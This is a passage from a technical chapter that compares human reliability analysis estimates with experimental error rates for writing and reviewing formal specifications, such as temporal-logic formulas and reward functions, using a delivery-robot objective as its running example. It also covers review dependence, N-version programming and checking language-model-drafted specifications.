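Structural engineers have measured errors in design work since the 1980s. Robert Melchers and his colleagues in Australia gave people short tasks taken from structural design, such as looking up a value in a table or doing a calculation. People got roughly 1 to 2 percent of these steps wrong. The Handbook's HEP for simple arithmetic is 0.01, so THERP was about right for these steps.

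A complete design has many steps. If each step has an error probability of 0.01 and the errors are independent, a 30-step design has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one error. Mark Stewart, who worked with Melchers, put error rates into event trees and simulated longer tasks, such as working out the loads on a building, so he could study the size of the errors as well as their number. In 2012 Johan de Haan, at Delft University of Technology, designed an HRA method for structural engineering and used it to calculate how errors in designing a beam would affect the chance that the beam would fail. His case study demonstrated the calculation but did not test the HEPs against counted errors.

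These studies are the closest engineering precedent for measuring the human error probability (HEP) of writing an objective, but the comparison has two limits. A designer can find the correct load in a table, but nobody can look up whether the operator wants every parcel delivered. Structures also have safety margins that formulas lack, so a beam will usually survive a load that the designer underestimated by 5 percent.

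### Why the safety standard gives no error probability

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 don't assign an HEP to the person who writes a specification. The standard separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. Identical relays wear out at different times, so engineers can estimate a failure rate for them. Specification errors are systematic. If the robot's formula has F where it needs G, every robot that uses it has the same fault until somebody changes the formula.

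The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures at four levels of safety integrity. For systematic faults, it instead recommends techniques for writing, reviewing and testing specifications, and the recommendations get stricter as the level rises. A company can therefore comply without estimating the chance that its specification is wrong.

This makes sense because an HEP of 0.02 means that about two in a hundred engineers would get the formula wrong. Once an engineer has written the formula, it is either right or wrong, and 0.02 is only the probability that everyone else should assign to its being wrong. The rate at which the robot will break the rule is a different quantity, which depends on how often it comes to a closed door. Putting 0.02 next to a relay's failure rate in a risk assessment would confuse the two.

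But nobody can tell from the standard how much a recommended technique helps, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. BAHAMAS was an attempt to fill this gap for nuclear software. Its developers were right that a plant's risk assessment can't leave software out, but they, like everyone else, lacked the data, which is largely why the gap exists.

### Why a share of incidents isn't an error rate

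People who want a number for specification errors often turn to *Out of Control*, a review of control-system failures that the UK Health and Safety Executive first published in 1995. It examined 34 incidents and attributed each to the stage at which its main cause arose:

| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
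| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

The 44 percent figure is a good reason to take specifications seriously, but it doesn't mean that 44 percent of specifications are wrong. Calculating an HEP requires the number of opportunities for error, and the review counted only systems that had failed. The 15 faulty specifications would account for 44 percent of those failures whether they came from 1,000 systems, an error rate of 1.5 percent, or from 100,000, a rate of 0.015 percent.

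The share of incidents attributed to specification can also change even if the specifications are no better or worse. If better maintenance and tighter control of later changes had prevented nine of the other 19 incidents, specification would have accounted for 15 of 25, or 60 percent.

The share also counts errors in choosing a requirement together with errors in writing it down. To estimate a human error probability for either kind, an analyst would need to know how many specifications companies wrote over the same period and how many had faults that never caused an incident.

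## How often do people get formal objectives wrong when someone measures it?

In an experiment, researchers set the tasks, so they know how many chances people had to make an error. The main problem with incident reports is that they lack this number. Several groups have asked people to write or interpret short formal specifications and counted the wrong answers. Writing and reading need separate error rates, because people who can explain a formula often can't write one.

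### Writing temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic (LTL), the notation of the delivery robot's formula. LTL also has an operator X, "next": X *p* is true if *p* holds at the next moment. Most of the questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. In one of them, people had to express in LTL that the red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A correct answer is:

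(¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

The red light stays off until it turns on for one moment, and then it stays off for good. A typical wrong answer is F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which requires a last moment when the light is on but allows it to flash any number of times before then. Four of the researchers' answers contained this kind of error.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested other groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* and added a version of LTL for runs that end. A robot that shuts down every evening would need this version, which can lead to mistakes of its own. For example, a formula might require that whenever a red light is on, it goes off for one state and then comes back on. Each state with the light on then requires another such state two steps later, so no run that ends can satisfy the formula if the light ever comes on.

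The table gives the results for writing formulas in both studies. The counts for the first three groups follow from the published percentages.

| Writers | Preparation | Wrong formulas | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 US students | Four lectures, a lab and two assignments | 134 of 285 | 47% |
| 11 US students | The same course a year later | 26 of 55 | 47% |
| 29 researchers | Some earlier experience of LTL | 16 of 58 | 28% |
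| 22 UK students | A lecture on each version of LTL, and an exercise | 38 of 180 | 21% |
| 18 UK students | The same | 45 of 180 | 25% |
| 24 researchers, mostly at a symposium on the finite version | Often experts | 32 of 95 | 34% |
| 31 US engineering students | A textbook | 41 of 62 | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course | One lecture and the earlier exercise | 76 of 120 | 63% |

The question sets differed, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the first three groups and the last one answered nearly the same writing questions. The error rate was 63 percent after one lecture, 47 percent after a longer course and 28 percent among researchers.

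The most common error in the earlier study was a missing G. Without its G, the robot's lab clause becomes *closed → ¬lab*, which applies only to the first moment, so the robot may enter the closed lab at any time after that. Seven of the researchers' 58 formulas (12 percent) had this type of error, which is 40 times the Handbook's rate of 0.003 for an omission. Many of these were probably mistakes rather than slips, because people also tended to read a formula with no G as if it applied at every moment. The Handbook's rate covers only items that the writer meant to include.

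Some answers marked wrong were right for a reading of the question that Greenman and colleagues hadn't intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" could mean that the light is on now or later, or that it is off now and then comes on. They found 18 such answers from the 57 students. If these didn't count as errors, the students' error rate would fall from 47 to about 41 percent. After the team reworded some questions, only one of the researchers' answers fit an unintended reading.

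The samples are also smaller than they look. In the later study, most groups had to write each sentence in both versions of LTL, and someone who misunderstood the sentence usually got both formulas wrong. For the sentence about a light that is on exactly once, 14 people wrote all 24 wrong formulas.

### Designing a reward function

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to design a reward function for a simulated agent. All of them had used or studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying to maximise its total reward, and more than half were doctoral students. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry.

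The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever it isn't hungry and 0 otherwise is correct and follows directly from the aim. All the available learning algorithms could learn from this function, but 97 percent of participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

Booth and colleagues worked out the best strategy under each submitted function and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as possible. Five of the 30 functions failed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, and 16 failed when they were in opposite corners. Participants had to write a function that worked in every layout, so the error rate was 53 percent per finished function.

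The main cause was a misunderstanding about how rewards add up. Most participants ranked the four states by how desirable they looked and assigned rewards to match. One person gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, since that is better than being both. The agent collected this reward at every step, so its best strategy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Only 30 percent of participants said anything that showed they were thinking about accumulated reward.

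These are clear examples of translation errors. Everyone knew the requirement, and it was correct.

### Reading and checking a specification

In both LTL studies, every group did better at reading LTL than at writing it. In the earlier study, students got 23 to 24 percent of their translations from LTL into English wrong, and researchers got 15 percent wrong. In the later study, the error rates were 16 percent for both groups of UK students, 20 percent for the symposium group, and 48 and 39 percent for the beginners.

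People can translate a formula into correct English without understanding it. Translating *red U green* as "red is on until green is on" only copies the operator into English. So Greenman and colleagues also showed people sequences of lights and asked whether each sequence satisfied a formula. About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 in the later course, showed signs of believing that *p* U *q* can be true even if *q* never happens. Only two of the 29 researchers made this error on the sequences. Someone could make the same error with the robot's first clause, where "until" requires that the delivery eventually takes place.

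*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) begins with another question about "until", whether *p* must become false when *q* becomes true. It doesn't have to, but some people in every group in the 2022 study thought it did. The research has also led to an interactive LTL tutor. If a tutor like this recorded every attempt, it could supply both the number of errors and the number of attempts, as simulator databases do for control-room work.

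Older experiments used Z, a notation for describing a system's states and the operations that change them. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot ran four experiments, reported in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, with 120 people who knew Z. Most were university staff, and the average experience was nearly five years. In one experiment, 40 people answered 16 multiple-choice questions about what follows from an "if … then" rule. A version for the robot would give the rule *closed → ¬lab*, state that the robot is not entering the lab, and ask what follows about the door. Nothing follows about the door, because the robot may also stay out of the lab when the door is open. On some questions like this, up to 45 percent of the people who saw them drew a false conclusion.

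Overall, people got 21 percent of the questions wrong when the rules were about colours and shapes, and 10 percent when they were about realistic systems such as a library database. In the other experiments, however, people did better on many tasks with the abstract version.

Vinter and colleagues then did something very close to human reliability analysis (HRA). They fitted a model that predicts the chance of an error from the reader's expertise, the type of inference and the type of content. After combining their constants, the model is:

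z = 2.38 + content + inference + expertise

P(error) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^z)

Abstract content subtracts 0.88, and realistic content adds 0. Being a novice subtracts 1.78, being proficient subtracts 0.02, and being an expert adds 0. The easiest inference, from "if *p* then *q*" and *p* to *q*, adds 2.92, and the fallacy in the robot question adds 0.

An expert making the easiest inference about a realistic system has a 0.5 percent chance of error (z = 5.30), while a novice faced with the fallacy in abstract terms has a 57 percent chance (z = −0.28). Error probabilities for the same notation therefore differ by a factor of more than 100, depending on the reader and the question. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) suggests that engineers could use such a model to write specifications that provoke fewer errors.

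The model is only a modest fit to the answers it was built from. It correctly classified 88 percent of them as right or wrong, but about 84 percent were right, so predicting that every answer was right would have done almost as well. The model is still the closest thing to a table of error probabilities for formal specifications, and unlike most of the Handbook's values, it is based on errors counted in the task itself.

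Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) set a harder task in *STL*. STL stands for signal temporal logic, which adds numerical quantities and time limits to the operators of LTL. The researchers showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for one team's moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

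Each person judged 30 specifications and got 13.6 right on average, an error rate of 55 percent. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who called all of them valid would have scored about 15. Participants tended to call specifications valid. They were usually right about the valid ones, but they misjudged more than half of those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

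People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Most participants had no such background, so 55 percent is not an estimate for engineers. The task involves both reading a formula and working out what it fails to rule out, as does checking the robot's objective for missing requirements.

Siu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the error rate of students on a specification course varied widely with the reading task. The students got 11 percent of questions wrong when recognising Z symbols, 21 percent when interpreting logical implications, and 37 percent when answering questions about incomplete operations.

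### Flawed tasks in published benchmarks

Developers measure AI systems on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a program can usually mark. Each task contains a formal objective, such as a test that software must pass or an answer that a solution must match. Specialists write these tasks at work rather than in a classroom, so audits of benchmarks are a useful check on the experiments.

OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) that about 30 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, are broken. Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) that an update to FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, corrected errors in 42 percent of its problems.

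These error rates are per finished task, and each task involves many decisions, such as how to word the problem, what the correct answer is, what the program will check and which solutions it should accept.

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) gives an error probability of 0.006 for writing an item. If each decision in writing a task has that probability and the decisions are independent, about 60 decisions per task would produce flaws in 30 percent of tasks, the rate for SWE-bench Pro, and about 90 would produce flaws in 42 percent, the rate for FrontierMath. With ten decisions per task, the error probability of each would have to be about 0.035 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.053 for FrontierMath. Nobody has counted the decisions, so we can't tell from the audits whether THERP's value is wrong.

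The audits also mix translation errors with requirement errors. Their rates leave out any errors that authors or reviewers corrected before publication.

For anyone who relies on a finished objective, the error rate per task is still more useful than the rate per decision. A delivery company cares whether its robot's objective is wrong, however many good decisions went into it. But we can't simply use the error rate for a long coding task as the error rate for a two-clause formula.

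### The measured rates beside the estimates

The LTL experiments allow a fairer comparison. For each question, participants wrote one formula for one short statement, which corresponds roughly to one clause of the robot's objective. The researchers who took part in the 2022 study had an error rate of 28 percent, and they are probably the closest match for the robot's engineer, who writes formulas regularly but has rarely used "until".

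The table shows the HRA estimates recalculated for a single statement. The higher THERP figure is based on counting each of the nine symbols in the formula about the red light as an item. The last column shows the measured 28 percent divided by each estimate.

| Method | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Measured rate ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.6% | 5.3% | 47 and 5 |
| HEART | 2% | 44% | 14 and 0.6 |
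| SPAR-H | 1.1% | 53% | 25 and 0.5 |
| CREAM | 1% | 20% | 28 and 1.4 |
| IDHEAS-ECA, with SPAR-H's base rates | 1.1% | 2.1% | 25 and 13 |

The measured error rate is 14 to 47 times the lower estimates, so none of them would count as accurate in Kirwan's test, which required estimates to be within a factor of 10 of the measured rate. Because the sample was only 58 formulas, the researchers' true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 38 percent, but even 19 percent is more than nine times the highest of the lower estimates.

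The higher estimates from HEART, SPAR-H and CREAM are all within a factor of two of the measured rate, so an analyst who had described the engineer's work as complex or poorly understood would have come close. This gives some support to the categories in those methods, but not to the methods as predictors, because the same analyst could have chosen the lower estimate and still followed the methods.

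If both clauses of the robot's formula were as hard as the test questions, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.72² ≈ 48 percent, compared with THERP's 1.2 percent. The 48 percent figure is probably too high, because the lab clause fits a standard pattern that an experienced engineer has written many times.

The gap between the estimated and measured error rates is similar for reward functions. THERP gives an error probability of about 2.4 percent if each of the four numbers counts as an item. The measured rate was 53 percent, which is 22 times as high.

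### Other explanations for the gap

Despite the gap, the lower estimates may still be right for ordinary engineering work, because the experiments differ from that work in several ways.

The fact that many participants were students explains little of the error rate. Replacing the 57 students with researchers reduced it from 47 to 28 percent, less than a factor of two. In the later study, the students had error rates of 21 and 25 percent, lower than the symposium group's 34 percent. Only 11 of the 24 people in the symposium group said they knew the finite version of the logic, and some may have rushed, since ten answered in a 15-minute slot at the event. Recent practice and enough time may matter more than seniority.

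Unfamiliar notation matters more for beginners. The engineering students who had only a textbook got 66 percent of their formulas wrong, and eight of their answers reflected a belief that X covers every state up to the next one. Notation also misled trained students. The 57 students used software in which X was written "after", and some wrote "red after blue" as they would in English, which the software accepted as a valid formula with a different meaning. The next year's students had the clearer name "next_state", but their error rate was still 47 percent. The researchers could use whichever notation they liked. Siu and colleagues also replaced the symbols with English words, which participants preferred, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy.

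The choice of questions could explain much more. Greenman and colleagues began with questions from an earlier group of 90 students and kept those that had revealed the most misunderstandings. An engineer's normal work presumably contains many easier sentences. Suppose that one sentence in ten is as hard as the test questions, with an error rate of 28 percent, and the rest have an error rate of 1 percent. The average would be:

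(0.1 × 0.28) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.037

An error rate of 3.7 percent is only about two to six times the lower estimates. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody has measured how often such sentences turn up in real objectives. But an operator might well ask a robot to do something "exactly once" or "not three times in a row". The test formulas were also short and described only three lights, so real objectives may be harder in other ways.

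The first group of UK students answered the 2022 LTL questions as homework after a single lecture and got 8 percent wrong, compared with roughly a quarter for the 57 US students. The UK students may have done better because they had chosen a course devoted to this kind of logic. These figures combine reading and writing, and the UK students' error rate for writing alone was probably higher than 8 percent. Even 8 percent is 4 to 13 times the lower estimates.

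Low stakes are harder to rule out, because no robot depended on the answers and the 57 students got full credit for any honest attempt. If the factor of 0.008 that Sandia applied to laboratory data held here, the researchers' 28 percent error rate would fall to about 0.2 percent, below every estimate in the table. But that factor came from weapons work, and it seems implausible for people who misunderstand an operator, since taking more care doesn't help someone who is sure that "until" means something else. Booth's participants could earn a bonus for a good result, and more than half of them still submitted a faulty reward function.

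The remaining difference is in the tools available. Participants in the 2022 study could check that a formula was grammatical, but most had no program to show them what behaviour it allowed. This makes the comparison fairer in one sense, because the HRA estimates are for errors before any review. But an engineer at work might run a formula through such a program several times while writing it, without thinking of that as review.

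Booth's participants could test their work by training an agent, watching the results and changing the reward function, and on average they tried about four functions. Each training run used a single random layout, so a function that worked only when food and water were close together could look fine. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had discarded a function that did considerably better with at least one standard learning algorithm. Nobody has yet given the same statements to people with and without a checking tool, so we don't know how much of the 28 percent such a tool would remove.

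## How much can review and testing lower the estimate?

An engineer rarely loads a formula straight into the robot. A colleague may read it first, or a program may show what behaviour it allows. The estimates from human reliability analysis (HRA) so far apply before any of this happens. To allow for a review, an analyst multiplies two probabilities:

P(error remains) = P(author makes it) × P(checker misses it, given that the author made it)

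A checker who catches 95 percent of errors in general may catch far fewer of the errors that the author tends to make, because the checker may tend to make them too.

### Five levels of dependence

In Bell and Swain's control-room example, two operators deal with a leak. One works at the panels while the other is mostly busy on the telephone, directing a third man who is changing valves elsewhere in the plant. Bell and Swain judge that the man on the telephone will catch about half of his colleague's errors, which lowers a 0.02 chance of omitting a step to about 0.01.

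They call this "high dependence", one of five levels in the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). In the table, N is the checker's ordinary human error probability (HEP), the chance of missing an error unrelated to the checker's own weaknesses. The last two columns use assumed values of 0.006 for the author's HEP and 0.05 for N.

| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses the error | With N = 0.05 | Error remains after review |
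|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.098 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.19 | 0.0011 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.525 | 0.0032 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.006 |

Depending on the level of dependence assumed, the same review can therefore divide an error's probability by twenty, halve it or leave it unchanged. The level also limits how much a better checker can help. Even if N were zero, the checker would miss one error in two under high dependence, one in seven under moderate and one in twenty under low. BAHAMAS, the software method from Idaho National Laboratory, divides the error probability by about 55 for one complete review, a larger reduction than THERP allows at any level of dependence above zero.

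Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five equations as one. If *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, then:

P(checker misses it) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × N

THERP sets *a* at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. Yang and Park point out that these values never had a documented basis. They add that analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years, although the Handbook recommended revising them. Yang and Park estimated *a* from the errors of student operators on a simplified reactor simulator and got values from about 0.2 to 1 for eight pairs of actions. Each value rests on only one or two double failures, and the eight exclude pairs with no double failure, so the results probably overstate dependence. The results also concern one action following another, not a person checking somebody else's work.

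### A reviewer who reads the same sentence

Bell and Swain give no firm rules for choosing a level of dependence. The analyst first rules out zero and complete dependence, then picks low if the case is much nearer to zero, high if it is very near to complete, and moderate if neither is clearly true. An analyst can also estimate directly how often the second person would make an error after the first person has made one.

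For the robot's formula, the level of dependence depends on what caused the error. If the engineer meant G but typed F, a colleague who knows the notation has no particular reason to miss it, so low dependence seems fair. If the engineer believes that *p* U *q* can be true when *q* never happens, a colleague who took the same course may well believe it too, as many of Greenman's students did.

Review is less effective when the requirement is ambiguous. Suppose the author takes *lab* to mean "enters the lab", when the operator wants the robot out of the room whenever the door is closed. A reviewer who reads the operator's sentence the same way will find the formula correct, even on a second reading. An analyst should assume at least high dependence here, and complete dependence is closer to the truth if the reviewer has only that sentence to work from. A reviewer who calls the operator is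 much more likely to catch the error.

An analyst should therefore estimate these errors separately. If half of an author's errors are slips with low dependence and half are shared misreadings with complete dependence, the reviewer misses (0.5 × 0.098) + (0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.55 of them. This is close to THERP's figure for high dependence, but a second reviewer would catch few of the remaining errors because nearly all of them are misreadings.

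The NRC has developed a newer dependence model based on how the first failure changes the context of the second action. This suits formulas better than considering whether two people share a room or a procedure. A reviewer who sees the finished formula before thinking about the requirement is working in a context that the author's error has created.

### How often does a checker miss an error?

The value of N needs support too. The final version of Swain and Guttmann's Handbook puts the chance of missing somebody else's error at 0.1 for a routine check with written materials, 0.2 for one without them, and 0.05 for a special one-off check. These figures are for people checking things like valve positions. Because they concern other people's errors, they may already allow for some dependence, and an analyst who also applies the equations would then count it twice.

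One of the Electric Power Research Institute's decision trees comes closer to the task of reading a formula, because it covers misunderstanding the logic of a written instruction. An instruction that contains "not" and joins its conditions with "and" has an HEP of 0.6 percent if the crew has practised it and 1.9 percent if it hasn't. Mixing "and" with "or" raises these to 1.6 and 4.9 percent. The robot's formula has two "nots" and one "and", so the first pair of figures would apply. But the tree has no branch for "until" or "always", and the researchers in Greenman's first study got 15 percent of their translations from logic into English wrong, about eight times the 1.9 percent figure.

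If the author's error rate is the 28 percent measured for researchers, a reviewer with an N of 0.05 leaves 1.4 percent of statements wrong under zero dependence and about 15 percent under high dependence. Choosing the dependence level deserves more care than choosing N.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

A company might try to avoid dependence by having people work separately. This was the idea behind N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides each output. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input.

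*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

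Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared failures. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. Some programmers checked for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone, or that testing might remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which they had cleaned up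 after an earlier experiment.

The experiment is strong evidence against assuming zero dependence between two people who solve the same problem. It doesn't give a value of *a* for a reviewer, because no participant reviewed another's work. Independent authors also have an advantage over a reviewer because neither has seen the other's answer.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which they blamed more than Knight and Leveson had. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

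Two engineers could separately write formulas for the robot's objective and use a program to test whether they mean the same thing. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project that did this with two formal specifications and found faults before anyone had written the software. If both formulas are wrong in different ways, the errors will usually be caught, because the engineers return to the requirement whenever the meanings differ. The method fails only when both engineers write the same wrong formula, which may happen if they share a misconception about "until".

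### How many requirement faults do inspectors find?

Reviewers can also inspect the requirement itself. In 1992, Michael Schneider, Johnny Martin and W. T. Tsai planted faults in a requirements document and gave it to nine inspection teams. Each team found only a minority of the faults, but together they found many more than any one team did. So separate readers notice different faults, and their errors are not completely dependent.

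Three years later, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili compared ways of reading such documents, using teams drawn from 48 graduate students. A general checklist worked no better than reading without one. Readers found more faults when each had a specific class of fault to look for and questions to ask about it. Meetings to pool the results brought no net improvement, because the teams lost about as many genuine faults in discussion as they gained. The trial gives an analyst little support for counting a review meeting as another independent check.

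Other researchers have tried to guide the search for faults using HRA's categories. *Development of a Human Error Taxonomy for Software Requirements* (2018) reviewed the literature on requirements and psychology, and sorted the errors it found into Reason's categories of slips, lapses and mistakes. *Using Human Error Models to Improve the Quality of Software Requirements* turned the taxonomy into an inspection method. Inspectors work back from a fault to the error that probably caused it, then look for other faults with the same cause.

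Suppose an inspector notices that nobody has specified what happens to a parcel that the robot can't deliver. The operator probably pictured only normal runs. The inspector may then look for other results of the same error, ask what else can go wrong in a corridor, and discover the missing rule about people. This is one of the few checks that could uncover a requirement error, because it starts from how people think rather than what they wrote.

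The evidence so far supports the method as an aid to inspectors, but doesn't provide a recovery probability. *Application of human error theories in detecting and preventing software requirement errors* describes two studies that used the taxonomy to detect defects and an analysis of whether it helps prevent them. Extra faults found in such trials may not be due to the taxonomy, because inspectors who read a document twice will find more the second time with or without one. Calculating a miss rate also requires knowing how many faults the document contained. *Using Human Error Models to Improve the Quality of Software Requirements* starts from the position that existing methods can't ensure that developers find even a large portion of the faults.

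### What traces, simulators and model checkers can catch

Software can remove some of the dependence between author and reviewer. A program can show the engineer a trace, which lists what is true at each moment of one possible run. If the robot enters the closed lab in that trace, and the program reports that the formula allows it, she can see that something is wrong even if she still believes that F means "always", because she only needs to know what she wants the robot to do.

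Such a run is easy to find for this error. Take runs of five moments in which the door is equally likely to be open or closed and the robot equally likely to enter the lab or not. The version of the lab clause with F and the version with G disagree on about 76 percent of them:

1 − (3/4)⁵ − (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.76

Random tests are less likely to catch rarer faults. One of Knight and Leveson's students used the wrong variable in a calculation, a simple error that caused 1,297 failures in a million tests. A program with that fault has a 77 percent chance of passing 200 random tests. The "until" clause has a further difficulty, because a short run can't show whether a missing delivery is late or will never happen.

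A model checker searches all possible runs of a model of the robot for one that breaks the formula. For the "until" clause, it could return a run in which the robot picks up a parcel and then waits in a corridor forever, from which the engineer would learn that her formula requires a delivery. But with F in the lab clause, it would report success for any robot that starts outside the lab. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the formula is right. Engineers should use the feature, available in many tools, that looks for clauses that are true for trivial reasons.

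Simulation shows behaviour in a fuller setting, and the operator can watch it without knowing any logic. The results depend on the cases chosen, as Booth's participants found with their random layouts.

Neither these tools nor a human reviewer can find an unwritten requirement by comparing the formula with the written one. The formula's five propositions don't include people, so no trace made from them can show the robot hitting a person. A simulator could show it, but only if its developer had put people in the building. Knight and Leveson faced the same limit, since they would not have noticed a fault shared by all 27 programs and the reference program.

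An analyst should apply credit for review only to translation errors. If the translation HEP is 0.006 and the probability of a missing requirement is 0.02 (an invented figure), the total is about 0.026. A review against the text under high dependence lowers the total to about 0.023, and a perfect review would lower it to 0.02.

### When a language model writes the draft

Increasingly, a language model can write the formula and a person only has to approve it. She can no longer mistype G, but the result then depends entirely on how often she notices a bad draft.

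Bad drafts are not rare. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) pooled the output of several models on a benchmark, and their specifications passed its test for 36 percent of the problems. Human-written ones passed for 30.5 percent. The comparison favours the models, because several of them attempted each problem. The test may also reject some sound specifications, since most human-written ones fail it, so the 64 percent of problems the models failed isn't an error rate. The models and the people succeeded on rather different problems, which suggests that comparing a person's specification with a model's could expose errors in both.

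Other studies examine how drafts go wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gives a model a requirement and a faulty program, without mentioning the fault, to test whether the specification it writes follows the requirement. If the specification follows the program instead, a reviewer who compares the specification with the program will find that they match. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tests whether drafts preserve a program's intended behaviour and whether a verification tool accepts them.

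These studies measure the drafts, not the people who would approve them. There seems to be no published figure for how often engineers accept wrong formulas from a language model. The closest comes from Siu and colleagues, whose participants misjudged more than half of the specifications that allowed their team to lose. Those participants were mostly untrained, so engineers may do better.

Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues tested a similar idea on ordinary code in 2024. The 15 programmers in their study judged AI-written code more accurately when the system also showed them example tests to accept or reject. This fits the argument for traces, but the group was small and the task did not involve writing logic.

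In THERP, approving a draft counts as checking somebody else's work, with N between 0.05 and 0.2 before any adjustment for dependence. HEART has several task descriptions that could apply. Type C, a complex task that needs comprehension, has a revised HEP of 0.17 and fits a reviewer who works out what the formula means. Type D, a fairly simple task done quickly, has an HEP of 0.06 and describes how a busy reviewer might treat the job. Choosing Type D would give a careless review a lower error probability than a careful one, even though reading the formula quickly doesn't make it simpler.

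HEART also has a type for responding to a command with help from an automated supervisory system, with an original HEP of only 0.00002. This type doesn't fit the review of a draft, even though a machine is involved, because it assumes that the machine interprets the situation accurately, and the reviewer has to decide whether it does.

Type C is the best match, but its estimate may still be too low. Suppose a model gets 28 percent of its formulas wrong, the same rate as the researchers, and a reviewer accepts every correct draft and half of the wrong ones. She approves 86 drafts in 100, and 14 of those, about one in six, are wrong. She could probably do better by writing her own formula before seeing the model's, so that the draft can't influence her reading of the requirement, and then having a program compare the two. However, this would use up much of the time the model was supposed to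 save.

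## Which parts of writing an AI objective lie outside the tested range?

The estimates so far treat writing the robot's objective as one task, or divide it by clause or symbol. But the engineer does several different tasks. She agrees with the operator on what the robot should do, chooses propositions and thresholds, writes the formula, enters it into a computer, and revises it after seeing how the trained robot behaves. Researchers have tested human reliability analysis (HRA) mostly on licensed crews responding to simulated accidents, and some of the engineer's tasks resemble that work much less than others do.

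| Part of the work | Closest task in HRA | Main difference | Within the tested range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is wanted | Diagnosing a plant fault | The right answer may not be settled | No |
| Choosing propositions and thresholds | Reading a value from a gauge | She has to choose the value herself | No |
| Composing the formula | Writing an item in a procedure | She has no steps to follow and must reason about meaning | No, though experiments on temporal logic have measured it |
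| Entering the formula | Writing down a number, picking one of several identical controls | Very little | Nearly |
| Revising it after training | Changing a written procedure | The Handbook has no value even for the procedure | No |

HRA is most credible for typing the finished formula, which is the easiest part of the work to match to an HRA task and also the easiest to automate. A human error probability (HEP) of 0.001 to 0.003 seems fair, although the simulator studies had too few crews to test rates that low. F and G are next to each other on most keyboards, and typing one for the other leaves a grammatical formula that no editor would flag. The engineer can avoid most such slips by pasting the formula or generating it with software. Spichkova recommended automating some steps of formal specification partly to take the person out of them.

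Composing the formula is harder to place inside or outside the tested range. The crews at Halden had written emergency procedures, so an analyst could go through a procedure and ask which steps a crew might skip. The robot's engineer has no such procedure. She might sketch a few runs of the robot and look for a formula that fits them, while a colleague might edit a stock pattern. The two may share no steps to which an analyst could assign an error probability. The experiments on temporal logic avoided this problem by grading only the finished formula.

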